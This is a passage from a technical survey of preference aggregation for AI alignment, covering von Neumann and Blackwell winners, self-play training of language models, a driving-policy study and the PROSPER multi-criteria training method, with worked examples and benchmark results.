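A simpler lottery picks a criterion at random and chooses the best alternative on it. This method satisfies population- and cloning-consistency but ignores good compromises. Suppose A, B and C are each best on one of three criteria, and D is second on all three. D beats each of the others on two criteria, so D is the von Neumann winner, but the simpler lottery never chooses it.

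### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, study Arrow's theorem when outcomes can include lotteries, so that each voter, or here each criterion, has preferences between lotteries. They keep a Pareto condition and independence, and replace the ban on dictators with the stronger requirement that the rule treat all criteria alike.

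They require preferences to be *continuous*, so that tiny changes in a lottery cannot reverse a strict preference, and *convex*, so that, for example, a mixture of two lotteries that are both better than r is also better than r. They also require a technical symmetry condition, but not transitivity. Continuity and convexity are enough to guarantee an unbeaten lottery over any list of alternatives.

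With at least four alternatives and a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences, these conditions can be met only if every criterion prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when a draw from p is more likely to rank above a draw from q than below it. With at least five alternatives, only one rule meets the conditions. It prefers the lottery whose draw is more likely to rank higher on a randomly chosen criterion. The von Neumann winners are the lotteries that are unbeaten under this rule.

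The restriction on preferences is severe. If the policies rank A, B, C, D from most to least comfortable, then C for certain and an even chance of A or D must count as equally good on comfort, however uncomfortable D is. If each criterion instead ranks lotteries by their average scores, as standard utility theory recommends, and those scores can vary freely, the impossibility result applies again.

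Even one criterion can then have cyclic preferences between lotteries. With the same comfort ranking, consider these three:

| Lottery | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| r | 0 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

A draw from p is more comfortable than a draw from q 60 per cent of the time. A draw from q is more comfortable than one from r 40 per cent of the time and less comfortable 36 per cent of the time, with ties in the rest. A draw from r is more comfortable than one from p 60 per cent of the time, which completes a cycle. Brandl and Brandt accept such cycles because choosing well requires only an unbeaten option, and they cite experiments in which people compared lotteries this way. Their theorem therefore avoids Arrow's result partly by giving up the ordering condition. It is most useful to someone who has to choose but doesn't need a ranking.

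### Self-play

Linear programming requires the whole preference matrix, which is impractical if the alternatives are all the answers that a language model could write. *Self-play* approaches the winner step by step. It starts with a lottery that gives every alternative some probability, and repeats three steps:

1. Find how often each alternative beats a draw from the current lottery.
2. Multiply each alternative's probability by exp(η × its win rate), where η is a positive step size.
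3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

In the example with A, B and C, let the first lottery give each policy a probability of one third. A beats this lottery 43 per cent of the time, and B and C each beat it 53 per cent of the time. With η = 1, the next lottery gives A a probability of 0.312 and B and C 0.344 each. B then has the highest win rate and grows fastest, which in time helps A, then C, then B again. The lottery can keep circling the von Neumann winner without settling, but the average of all the lotteries so far approaches it.

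This works because the method has low *regret*, meaning that no single alternative would have done much better, on average, against the same sequence of lotteries. Each lottery beats itself exactly half the time. So if the average regret is at most ε, no alternative beats the averaged lottery with probability above 1/2 + ε. For d alternatives and T rounds, a suitable step size makes ε at most √(ln d / 2T). With three alternatives, about 5,500 rounds guarantee that no alternative beats the averaged lottery more than 51 per cent of the time. Making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

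*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) extends self-play to conversations with several turns. Its "optimistic" method also uses the previous round to anticipate the next one, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes only about ten times as many updates.

Averaging is awkward for language models, because developers would have to store every version and draw one at random for each prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that, under another optimistic method, the latest lottery itself converges quickly if some winning lottery gives every alternative a positive probability. That condition is unlikely to hold for all possible answers, because every answer, including gibberish, would have to beat the winning lottery half the time.

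### Training language models from general preferences

A language model is already a lottery, since it normally picks its words at random from a probability distribution. A von Neumann winner would be a model whose answers people prefer to those of any rival model at least half the time.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes one method, Nash learning from human feedback. Developers first train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent cyclic preferences. Developers then train the language model towards an equilibrium of the preference game. On a summarization task, a model trained this way beat one trained with a reward model 59.8 per cent of the time. Developers usually also penalize the language model for moving far from its starting point,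 which makes training more stable but generally moves the equilibrium away from the true von Neumann winner.

Direct Nash Optimization, another method, has a theoretical version that converges to the equilibrium on average and a simpler practical version. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently rebuilt the practical version. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated these and one of its own. The model then trained on pairs of answers with a large enough gap in ratings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent for Mistral 7B.

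These gains are large, but they come from single runs in 2024, and GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent. Judges tend to favor models trained on their own output. When larger open models did the rating instead, the gains were 62 per cent as large for Llama and 82 per cent as large for Mistral, so GPT-4o's bias toward its own style probably doesn't explain all of the gains.

The results are weaker evidence for the game-theoretic part of the method. The rater gave each answer a numerical score, and ranking answers by score cannot produce a cycle, so the training pairs for a prompt in any one round could not contain the cyclic preferences that the theory was designed to handle. Tsai and colleagues also note that the theoretical guarantees do not carry over to the practical version.

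Benchmark results do not show a clear advantage over single scores either. Tsai and colleagues cite a win rate of 42.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 for a Llama 3 8B model trained with INPO, a self-play method, and 44.7 per cent for one trained with SimPO, which assumes that each answer has a score. The models had different starting points, so the comparison is rough. The benchmark is also easy to exploit: a program that gave the same specially designed answer to every prompt reached 86.5 per cent.

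Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that training against one opponent at a time makes a model oscillate. They train against several at once and report better results than two-player methods. Their criticism applies to the training process, since a von Neumann winner is already preferred at least half the time against any opponent. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the symmetry argument needs P(i, j) and P(j, i) to add up to one, which several current preference models do not guarantee.

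### Objections to choosing by lottery

Some people will not accept chance in an important decision. The lottery involves chance only when no alternative beats all the others, and sometimes people can divide a resource instead of drawing lots. Brandl and Brandt's 2017 paper gives the example of 100 delegates whose majority preferences over four proposed tax budgets form a cycle. The winning lottery has weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 on three of the proposals, and the delegates can mix those budgets in the same proportions. But mixing them this way assumes that the value of additional spending on a department does not diminish as its budget grows.

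The guarantee also applies only before the draw. In the example with A, B and C, the lottery picks A a third of the time, and 80 per cent of people would then prefer C. If the carmaker always chose B, at most 60 per cent would prefer any one alternative. A carmaker that installs one policy for years and worries about complaints might reasonably choose B. The lottery makes more sense for repeated choices, such as a new draw for each trip.

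The lottery also does not guarantee minorities a share. If A and B are the only alternatives and 70 per cent of people prefer A, the lottery always picks A. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth change to the payoffs can make the equilibrium match people's preferences exactly in general.

The probabilities do not provide a ranking, as A and C show, and many alternatives may have a probability of zero. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses these lotteries to compare AI models, also shows that a small change in the mix of users can shift the probabilities considerably. If A beat B 51 per cent of the time in the example, B would have a probability of 0.59. If A beat B only 49 per cent of the time, B would beat both rivals and have a probability of one. However, Bhatia and colleagues point out that the lottery's performance is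 more stable than its probabilities. After the change from 51 to 49 per cent, B would beat the old lottery only 50.8 per cent of the time.

The theory also assumes that preferences are linear in the probabilities, so that a lottery's win rate is the average of the win rates of its alternatives. This is true by definition if people compare a single draw with a rival, but it may fail if they judge the mixture as a whole, as when a car switches between policies during a trip. Suppose 60 per cent of passengers prefer A to B. By linearity, an even mixture beats B 55 per cent of the time and A 45 per cent of the time. But if A is too slow and B too rough, most passengers might prefer the mixture to either. Bhatia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their driving study, and therefore assume linearity only within each criterion.

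## The Blackwell winner

The von Neumann winner can miss a good compromise. In Bhatia and colleagues' opening example, 60 per cent of people prefer a comfortable driving policy, A, to a fast one, B, but most prefer an even mixture of the two to either one. A is still the von Neumann winner, because under linear overall preferences no mixture can beat it.

The overall comparison of A with B cannot reveal the mixture's appeal, so Bhatia and colleagues use people's answers on each criterion and assume linearity only within each criterion. They then need a rule for combining the criteria, because the lottery that does best on comfort is rarely the one that does best on speed. They specify in advance which combinations of scores are good enough, then choose the lottery whose scores come closest to them, which they call the *Blackwell winner*.

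### Score vectors and target sets

Suppose 80 per cent of people find A more comfortable than B, and 80 per cent find B faster. The score vector for A against B is then (0.8, 0.2), with comfort first. Lotteries also have score vectors. An even mixture of A and B, compared with A, scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 on comfort and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 on speed. Compared with B, it scores 0.65 on comfort and 0.35 on speed.

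A *target set* S contains the acceptable score vectors. If a vector is in S, any vector that is at least as high on every criterion must also be in S. For their main results, Bhatia and colleagues also assume that S is *convex*, which means that any average of acceptable vectors is acceptable. They give two examples. One set requires at least 0.4 on both comfort and speed. The other requires at least 0.3 on each and a total of at least 0.9.

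Ideally, a lottery would have an acceptable score vector against every rival. If no lottery does, the next best thing is a small miss. There are several ways to measure a miss, and the simplest is to find the smallest number m such that changing each score by at most m would make the vector acceptable. If P(p, q) is the score vector of lottery p against lottery q, and dist is the size of the miss, the Blackwell winner is the lottery p that minimizes

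v(p) = max over q of dist(P(p, q), S).

In this game, one player picks p to bring the score vector close to the target set, and the other then picks q to keep it as far away as possible. The second player never needs a lottery, because the score vector against a lottery is an average of the score vectors against its alternatives, and an average of vectors is never further from a convex set than the furthest of them. So we only need to check p against each single alternative.

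| Choice | Worst rival | Comfort | Speed | Miss if both scores must reach 0.4 | Miss if both must reach 0.3 and total 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Even mixture | A | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0 |

The even mixture is a Blackwell winner under both targets, and it is the only one if both scores must reach 0.4. Under the looser target, every lottery that gives A a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 has an acceptable score vector against both rivals, so all of these lotteries are Blackwell winners and the method provides no way to choose between them. With a single criterion and a target of at least one half, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner.

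### Two alternatives in complete conflict

A lottery that scored at least one half on every criterion against every rival would be a von Neumann winner on all the criteria at once. Bhatia and colleagues show how far short of this a lottery can fall by taking the strongest possible conflict, in which everyone prefers A to B on criterion 1 and B to A on criterion 2. Let p be the probability that the lottery picks A.

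| Rival | Score on criterion 1 | Score on criterion 2 | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p/2 | 1 − p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
| B | (1 + p)/2 | (1 − p)/2 | p/2 |

Raising p reduces the miss against A and increases the miss against B. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at p = 1/2. The Blackwell winner is therefore (1/2, 1/2), which misses the target by 1/4. Choosing A or B with certainty misses it by 1/2.

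No weighted sum of the criteria makes this lottery the only von Neumann winner. If criterion 1 has weight w and criterion 2 has weight 1 − w, A beats B with probability w in the weighted matrix, so A is the von Neumann winner when w is above one half and B is when w is below one half. When w is exactly one half, A and B tie and every lottery is a von Neumann winner, so equal weights give no reason to choose the even mixture over any other lottery.

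Target sets can reproduce any weighted sum. For given weights, let S contain every score vector whose weighted average is at least one half. A lottery then meets the target against every rival exactly when it is a von Neumann winner of the weighted matrix.

A target of one half on every criterion does not favor alternatives that are themselves good compromises. Take the earlier example in which A, B and C are each best on one of three criteria and D, the von Neumann winner, is second on all three. If everyone agrees on these rankings, D scores 0 against A on A's best criterion and misses the target by 1/2, the most possible. The Blackwell winner gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D zero. Its worst score is 1/6, so it misses by only 1/3. Scores depend on how many people prefer one alternative to another, not on how strongly they prefer it, so a close second place scores no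 better than a distant one.

### Reaching a target on average

The Blackwell winner is named after the statistician David Blackwell. His paper *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) extended von Neumann's minimax theorem to games in which each round produces a list of payoffs instead of a single number. When two players play such a game repeatedly, a target set is *approachable* if the first player can bring the average payoff as close to it as desired in the long run, whatever the second player does.

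Blackwell proved that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when the first player has an acceptable reply to every lottery the second player might use. In a preference game, a target of one half on every criterion always passes this test, because the first player can copy the second player's lottery and score exactly one half on each criterion. But copying requires knowing that lottery in advance. In the case of complete conflict, a player who moves second can hit the target, but one who must commit first misses it by 1/4. With one criterion, the order of play makes no difference, by the minimax theorem. Zhang and colleagues point out that this no longer holds once the game includes the worst case over several criteria, so self-play does not carry over directly.

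Repeated play lets the first player catch up. Under complete conflict, the first player can do this by copying the rival's previous choice. In each round, the first player's score on criterion 1 is one half plus half the difference between the two players' probabilities of choosing A. With copying, these differences cancel over time, except for the difference between the first player's probability in the first round and the rival's in the last. After T rounds, the average score on each criterion is therefore within 1/(2T) of one half, or within 0.005 after 100 rounds.

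Copying does not work in every game. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a rival could always choose the policy that beats its own last choice, and would then win every round after the first. Blackwell's own method works for any approachable convex set:

1. Average the score vectors so far. If the average is in the target set, play anything.
2. Otherwise, find the nearest point in the target set, and give each criterion a weight proportional to the gap between that point and the average.
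3. Play a lottery whose weighted score is at least as high as the nearest point's, whatever the rival does.

The lottery in step 3 exists because a weighted score is a single number, so the ordinary minimax theorem applies to it. Lecture notes from Columbia University state Blackwell's condition as the requirement that, for every flat boundary with the whole target set on one side, the first player can keep the expected payoff on that side.

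If the target is one half on every criterion, the weights in step 2 are proportional to the current shortfalls, and the von Neumann winner of the weighted matrix can be used in step 3. The method therefore uses a weighted sum in every round, but keeps shifting the weights towards the criteria that are below the target.

We can also see how quickly this works. Let g be the straight-line distance from the average to the target set after t rounds, and g′ the distance one round later. Step 3 ensures that the new score vector does not add to the miss in the direction of the current gap, which leaves

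(t + 1)²g′² ≤ t²g² + k,

where k is the number of criteria, since two vectors with entries between 0 and 1 are at most √k apart. Adding this up over T rounds gives a distance of at most √(k/T). Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same 1/√T rate. With two criteria, 20,000 rounds guarantee a distance of at most 0.01.

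A carmaker that installs one lottery cannot use this method because it has no opponent whose moves it can observe and respond to. The rival in the definition of the Blackwell winner is only a device for measuring how badly a lottery might compare with an alternative. Bhatia and colleagues therefore keep Blackwell's target set but drop the repeated game, and settle for a single lottery whose worst-case distance from the set is as small as possible.

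### Learning the winner from comparisons

The carmaker also has to estimate the preference tensor. The obvious method, which Bhatia and colleagues call the *plug-in estimator*, is to set each entry to the share of people who gave that answer and then compute the winner as if those shares were exact.

The computation is manageable because v(p) is convex, so a computer that keeps improving the lottery cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. If the target set just requires a minimum score tⱼ on each criterion j, the problem is a linear program. The computer looks for the probabilities pₐ and the smallest miss m ≥ 0 that satisfy

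Σ pₐPʲ(a, i) ≥ tⱼ − m

for every criterion j and every rival i, where the sum runs over all alternatives a and Pʲ is the preference matrix for criterion j.

If every estimated entry is within e of its true value, then each lottery's estimated miss is within e of its true miss. The plug-in lottery, which has the smallest estimated miss, may have a true miss up to e larger than estimated, and the best lottery's estimated miss may be up to e larger than its true miss. So the plug-in lottery's true miss is at most 2e above the smallest possible one.

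With d alternatives and k criteria, about d²k/ε² comparisons are enough to come within ε of the smallest miss with high probability, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. This assumes that the pair and the criterion for each comparison are chosen at random. The tensor has about d²k/2 entries, and estimating each to within ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons. The number of comparisons therefore grows in proportion to the number of criteria and to the square of the number of alternatives. If the miss is defined as the sum of the misses on all the criteria instead of the largest one, Bhatia and colleagues' bound rises to d²k³/ε².

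They also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. The proof assumes a target of one half on every criterion and measures a miss by the largest shortfall. It also requires at least four alternatives, at least two criteria, and a number of comparisons at least a constant times d⁴k. It uses two preference tensors that differ only slightly, on one pair of alternatives. In the first, one alternative ties with every other on every criterion, so choosing it meets the target. In the second, that alternative has a slight conflict with another one, and no lottery meets the target. A method with too little data to distinguish the tensors will do badly on at least one.

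A similar bound holds for other target sets with flat sides, as long as a conflict between two of the criteria can make the target harder to reach. The bound also requires enough comparisons, and how many depends on the target set. Particular problems can be much easier than the worst case. It is an open question how many comparisons someone could save by choosing them in response to earlier answers.

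These guarantees are loose for small studies. With about 50 answers per entry, as in the driving study, a typical sampling error is up to 0.07, and the largest error among 50 entries could easily exceed 0.15. The plug-in lottery might then miss by 0.3 more than the best lottery, though it will usually do better.

### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested their method on the five simulated driving policies. The cautious policy from the earlier figures was policy C, and the fast one was B. Policy A drove slowly in the right-hand lane, D steered towards other cars and obstacles, and E kept to the center lane and passed other cars when it could. Each policy drove on an empty road, through a course of cones and among other cars. Fifty people then compared all ten pairs of policies.

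Policy C beat each of the others overall, so it was the von Neumann winner. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the average of people's importance ratings and weights fitted to their overall comparisons. The test was therefore whether a Blackwell winner could beat C. The researchers had fixed two target sets, S₁ and S₂, before collecting any data.

| Criterion | Minimum score in S₁ | Minimum score in S₂ |
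|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| More predictable | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Quicker | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| More conservative | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Lower collision risk | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Less aggressive plus lower collision risk | no extra condition | 0.90 |

For S₁, the computed winner was R1, a mixture with probabilities of 0.31 for E, 0.30 for C, 0.15 each for B and D, and 0.09 for A. For S₂, it was R2, with 0.65 for E, 0.31 for C and a total of 0.04 for the other three. A second group of 41 people compared these mixtures with the basic policies.

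R2 beat C overall, with 27 people (66 per cent) choosing R2 and 14 choosing C. If people had been equally likely to choose either, 14 or fewer would have picked C only about 3 per cent of the time (one-sided p = 0.0298). R1 lost to both C, which 71 per cent of people preferred, and E, which 61 per cent preferred.

The evidence for R2 is weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers tried two target sets to test the hypothesis that some target set would produce a better lottery than C. A standard correction for two tests halves the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which the result narrowly misses. The same one-sided test in the opposite direction gives stronger evidence that R1 is worse than C (p of about 0.006). The calculation also treats the choice of people as the only source of chance. But people watched recordings of a limited number of runs, and R2 might have drawn the basic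 policies in a different order in other runs.

We can conclude little about S₁ from R1's defeat, because R1 was just one of many Blackwell winners for S₁. In the first group's data, policy E meets every minimum in S₁ against every rival, so the smallest possible miss is zero. E, R1 and many other lotteries all achieve this, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer R1 among them. S₂ is more restrictive. Policy E misses it by 0.02 and C by 0.14, and a mixture of just those two meets it only if C's probability is between 2/7 and 1/3.

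### Testing linearity on each criterion

The study also lets us check the assumption that scores are linear on each criterion. We can calculate from the first group's answers how often R2 should have beaten C on each question, and compare that with the second group's answers.

| Question | Share for R2 if scores are linear | Share that chose R2 over C |
|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 45% | 66% |
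| More predictable | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 45% | 59% |
| Overall | 42% | 66% |

The overall result fits Bhatia and colleagues' claim that overall preferences are not linear, but linearity also fails on most of the individual criteria. It predicts that R2 would lose to C on all five, yet R2 won on four. On conservativeness, R2 beat its prediction by 27 percentage points, which is hard to attribute to chance even in samples of this size. R1 did worse than predicted on conservativeness, winning 20 per cent of its comparisons with C instead of 44 per cent. As a result, R1 fell short of S₁ by 0.10 in the second group, although it met every minimum according to the first group.

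Some of these gaps may exist because the two groups contained different people, or because people who liked a policy overall rated it highly on everything. But some gaps would be expected anyway, because the mixtures drew a new policy every 18 time steps, so an 80-step recording could contain up to five draws. People were judging a car that changed its behavior along the way, rather than one basic policy picked at random.

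This is a problem for the theory as well as the study. If the car draws one policy for a whole trip, no mixture of A and B can beat both. If the car switches during the trip, a mixture can be better than both, but its score on a criterion need not be the average of its parts' scores. Suppose everyone can tell which of two cars is faster. An even mixture of A and B is visibly slower than B, so it scores 0 on speed against B, whereas linearity predicts 1/4. If the same is true of comfort, the mixture misses a target of one half on each criterion by 1/2, just as A and B do.

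The Blackwell winner is therefore most useful between these extremes, where people judge a mixture as a whole but their answers on each criterion are still close to an average. Quickness in the comparison of R2 with C is an example. For other criteria, the carmaker could build the most promising mixtures and ask people to compare them directly, as in the second part of the study.

### Who chooses the target set

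Bhatia and colleagues chose S₁ and S₂ themselves, to favor safer and less aggressive driving. They list how to automate this choice as an open problem. A company or a regulator may find a minimum score easier to discuss than a weight. For example, a minimum of 0.4 on collision risk means no rival may seem safer to more than 60 per cent of people.

What such a minimum requires in practice depends on which alternatives are on the list, so one extreme alternative that few people want can rule out a popular one. Policy C missed both S₁ and S₂ only because just 11 per cent of people found it quicker than B. Yet 70 per cent preferred C to B overall, and R2 almost never uses B. If the carmaker had left B off the list, C would have met both target sets on its own.

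Zhang and colleagues warn that if an opponent can choose both the rival and the criterion, every policy may look bad, even if some are clearly better than others. Suppose there are k alternatives and k criteria, and each alternative always wins on a different criterion, with ties between the rest. Against a target of one half on every criterion, any single alternative misses by 1/2, and the best lottery misses by 1/2 − 1/(2k). With ten criteria, the lottery misses by 0.45, hardly better than a single alternative. For training language models, they propose penalizing rivals that differ a lot from a reference model.

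Minimum scores can also bring weights back in another form. In the case of complete conflict, let the minimum be t₁ on criterion 1 and t₂ on criterion 2. If no lottery can meet both, and the minimums differ by at most one half, the Blackwell winner picks A with probability

p = 1/2 + t₁ − t₂.

With both minimums at 0.5, A and B are equally likely. If the carmaker lowers the minimum on criterion 2 to 0.3, the probability of A rises to 0.7. Someone who sets a lower minimum for speed than for safety has therefore decided that safety matters more, and roughly how much more.

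Setting the same minimum for every criterion does not avoid the decision. Zhang and colleagues show that if that minimum is at least one half, and the miss is measured by the largest shortfall, its exact value has no effect on the winner. The method picks the lottery with the highest worst score over all rivals and criteria, which is the same as preparing for the least favorable set of weights. A percentage point of comfort then counts for as much as a percentage point of safety. These points are shares of people, so they don't reflect how large each difference is. If everyone notices that one car arrives a minute earlier, it gets the same score on speed as a car that arrives an hour earlier.

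But target sets can express value judgments that a fixed list of weights cannot. In the case of complete conflict, only criterion 1 affects the miss against A, and only criterion 2 affects the miss against B. No single set of weights treats the two rivals this way. A target set can also represent the view that it is acceptable for a policy to seem slower than its rival to most people, but not to nearly everyone. The carmaker still has to make these value judgments.

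This freedom makes it important to choose the target set before looking at the results. For any lottery, however poor, we can build a target set from its score vectors against all the rivals by adding every weighted average of them, and then every vector that is at least as high as one of these on every criterion. This set is convex, and the lottery meets it perfectly. Meeting a target set is therefore a reason to choose a lottery only if there are independent grounds for that target.

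Passengers cannot easily provide those grounds. They can say whether a ride is too rough, but a minimum of 0.4 on comfort limits the share of passengers who may find some other ride smoother. Whoever is responsible for all the passengers, such as the carmaker or a regulator, should set that limit.

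## Training language models on several criteria without a single score

Companies that train language models often use another language model to compare answers, because collecting enough human comparisons is slow and expensive. Such a *judge model* can use a long checklist of criteria, and the checklist can change with the prompt. For example, it might include humor and a mention of the couple's dog for a wedding speech, but not for computer code. Zhang and colleagues adapted the Blackwell winner to this setting. Their method doesn't assume that each answer has its own score, so it still works when a judge's verdicts form a cycle, even on a single criterion.

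### How often judge models produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models judge which chatbot's answer followed an instruction better. For each trio of chatbots, they counted the instructions on which the verdicts violated transitivity. The rate was 4.0 to 8.5 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo and 21 to 23 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was barely better than the 25 per cent that coin flips would produce. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity most often when the three chatbots were about equally good.

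Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. This is reassuring for ranking chatbots, but training compares answers to one prompt at a time, and cycles remain in those comparisons.

Other studies of overall judgments give a similar range. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles among four models, one of which was clearly the best. Rates from different studies are not strictly comparable. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts as violations the cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie.

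Cycles also occur when the judge considers only one criterion. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of trios formed a cycle, but eight summaries make 56 trios, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. On fluency, the share of documents with a cycle reached two thirds for one judge. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier checklist experiment, cycles on single items became common once the judge compared enough answers to the same prompt.

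The cause of the cycles is less clear. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model had one ranking and made random errors, whenever it usually chose A over B and B over C, it would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed.

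Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model switches between several consistent rankings, like the person in the earlier example whose ranking depends on their mood. Using several rankings often predicted the choices better than using one. However, in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit had only one ranking, which cannot explain the violations. One model also needed almost five rankings for city populations, which are a matter of fact, so differences in values can hardly be the reason.

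### The worst criterion and the worst rival

For a single prompt, a language model is a lottery p over possible answers. Let Pʲ(p, q) be its average score against a rival lottery q on criterion j, according to the judge. Zhang and colleagues start from the Blackwell winner when every criterion has the same target minimum score, set at one half or higher. This winner is the lottery whose lowest score across all criteria and rivals is as high as possible.

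With only one criterion, self-play would find the desired lottery over answers, but the regret argument behind self-play requires the same criterion in every round. If the worst criterion keeps changing, an answer may do badly overall against the sequence of lotteries and still beat their average on one criterion.

No other version of the argument could work either, because it would imply that some lottery scores at least one half on every criterion against every rival. No such lottery exists in the earlier case of complete conflict, where the minimax theorem fails and moving first is a disadvantage.

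The model therefore has to move first and prepare for the worst reply. Training a second language model to find that reply would be expensive, and an unrestricted rival might make every model look bad. Zhang and colleagues deal with both problems by penalizing the rival for differing from a reference model r, which in their experiments is the model before training. The value of p is

V(p) = min over w and q of [Σ wⱼPʲ(p, q) + β KL(q‖r)],

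where the weights w are nonnegative and add up to one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(q‖r) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of qᵢ log(qᵢ/rᵢ) over all answers i. It is zero when the rival equals the reference model and grows as they diverge. A *maximum-entropy Blackwell winner* is a model with the highest possible value, averaged over prompts.

#### A formula for the rival

Fix the model and the weights, and let sᵢ be the model's weighted score against answer i. The expression in brackets is then Σ qᵢsᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/rᵢ), which we can rewrite as

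β KL(q‖q\*) − β log Z,

where Z = Σ rᵢ exp(−sᵢ/β) and q\*ᵢ = rᵢ exp(−sᵢ/β)/Z. Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest, at zero, when q = q\*. So the worst rival is the reference model with extra probability on the answers that the current model has trouble beating. Nobody has to train it.

Suppose the reference model writes one of two answers with equal probability, and on some criterion the current model scores 0.8 against the first and 0.2 against the second.

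| β | Rival's probability of the second answer | Value on this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.27 |
| close to 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

A large β turns the value into the average score against the reference model, and a small β turns it into the score against the hardest answer the reference model might give.

#### Why one criterion gets all the weight

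For any rival, a weighted average of the scores is at least as high as the lowest score. The penalty does not depend on the weights, so the worst weighting always puts all the weight on one criterion. The developer finds that criterion by computing −β log Z for each one and choosing the one with the smallest value. It can differ from prompt to prompt.

Which criterion is the worst also depends on β. Suppose the current model scores 0.45 against both answers on a second criterion, which gives a value of 0.45 for every β. The second criterion is then the worst at β = 1, where the table gives 0.46 for the first, but the first is the worst at β = 0.1.

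#### The PROSPER update

This leaves a problem with one player. V is concave, so improving the model step by step cannot leave it stuck at a solution that is only locally best. For each answer, the slope of V is the answer's win rate against the worst rival on the worst criterion. The ideal step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × its win rate) and rescales. Self-play uses the same step, but with win rates against the current model.

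A language model has too many possible answers to update one by one. The algorithm, called PROSPER, instead takes pairs of sampled answers y and z with win rates g(y) and g(z), and looks for new model parameters that make

log(p′(y)/p(y)) − log(p′(z)/p(z)) ≈ η(g(y) − g(z)),

where p′ is the new model. This is a regression with squared error. Taking the difference between two answers removes the rescaling factor, which would be impossible to compute. If one answer's win rate is 0.7 and the other's is 0.3, the ratio of their probabilities should grow by a factor of exp(0.4η).

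Zhang and colleagues prove that after T rounds, at least one of the models produced so far has a value close to the best possible. The gap is bounded by a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus a term for regression errors. The second term can be large if the best model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gives. The theory also assumes that a mixture of any two available models is itself available, which may not be true for neural networks of a fixed size. Paxton similarly warns that Blackwell's own guarantee does not apply directly to neural networks trained with approximate values. The experiments used only two rounds, so a bound for large T explains little about their results.

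### Results with 3B and 7B models

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on prompts from real conversations. A larger model had written a checklist for each prompt. The judge, Qwen3-14B, compared pairs of answers on each checklist item ten times, five with the answers in each order, using a scale from 0 to 4.

The main baseline was reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), in which a judge scores each answer separately on every item and a language model chooses the weights for averaging those scores. PROSPER was also compared with two simplified versions of itself. One asks for a single judgment on the whole checklist, and the other still uses the worst item but always takes the reference model as the opponent. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (adjusted for style) and AlpacaEval (adjusted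 for length), with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Training method | 7B, Arena-Hard | 7B, AlpacaEval | 3B, Arena-Hard | 3B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 25.3 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| RLCF | 43.9 | 17.2 | 22.9 | 11.6 |
| PROSPER, single judgment | 42.0 | 38.2 | 23.4 | 7.4 |
| PROSPER, fixed rival | 45.5 | 33.6 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| PROSPER | 46.1 | 37.6 | 24.6 | 20.9 |

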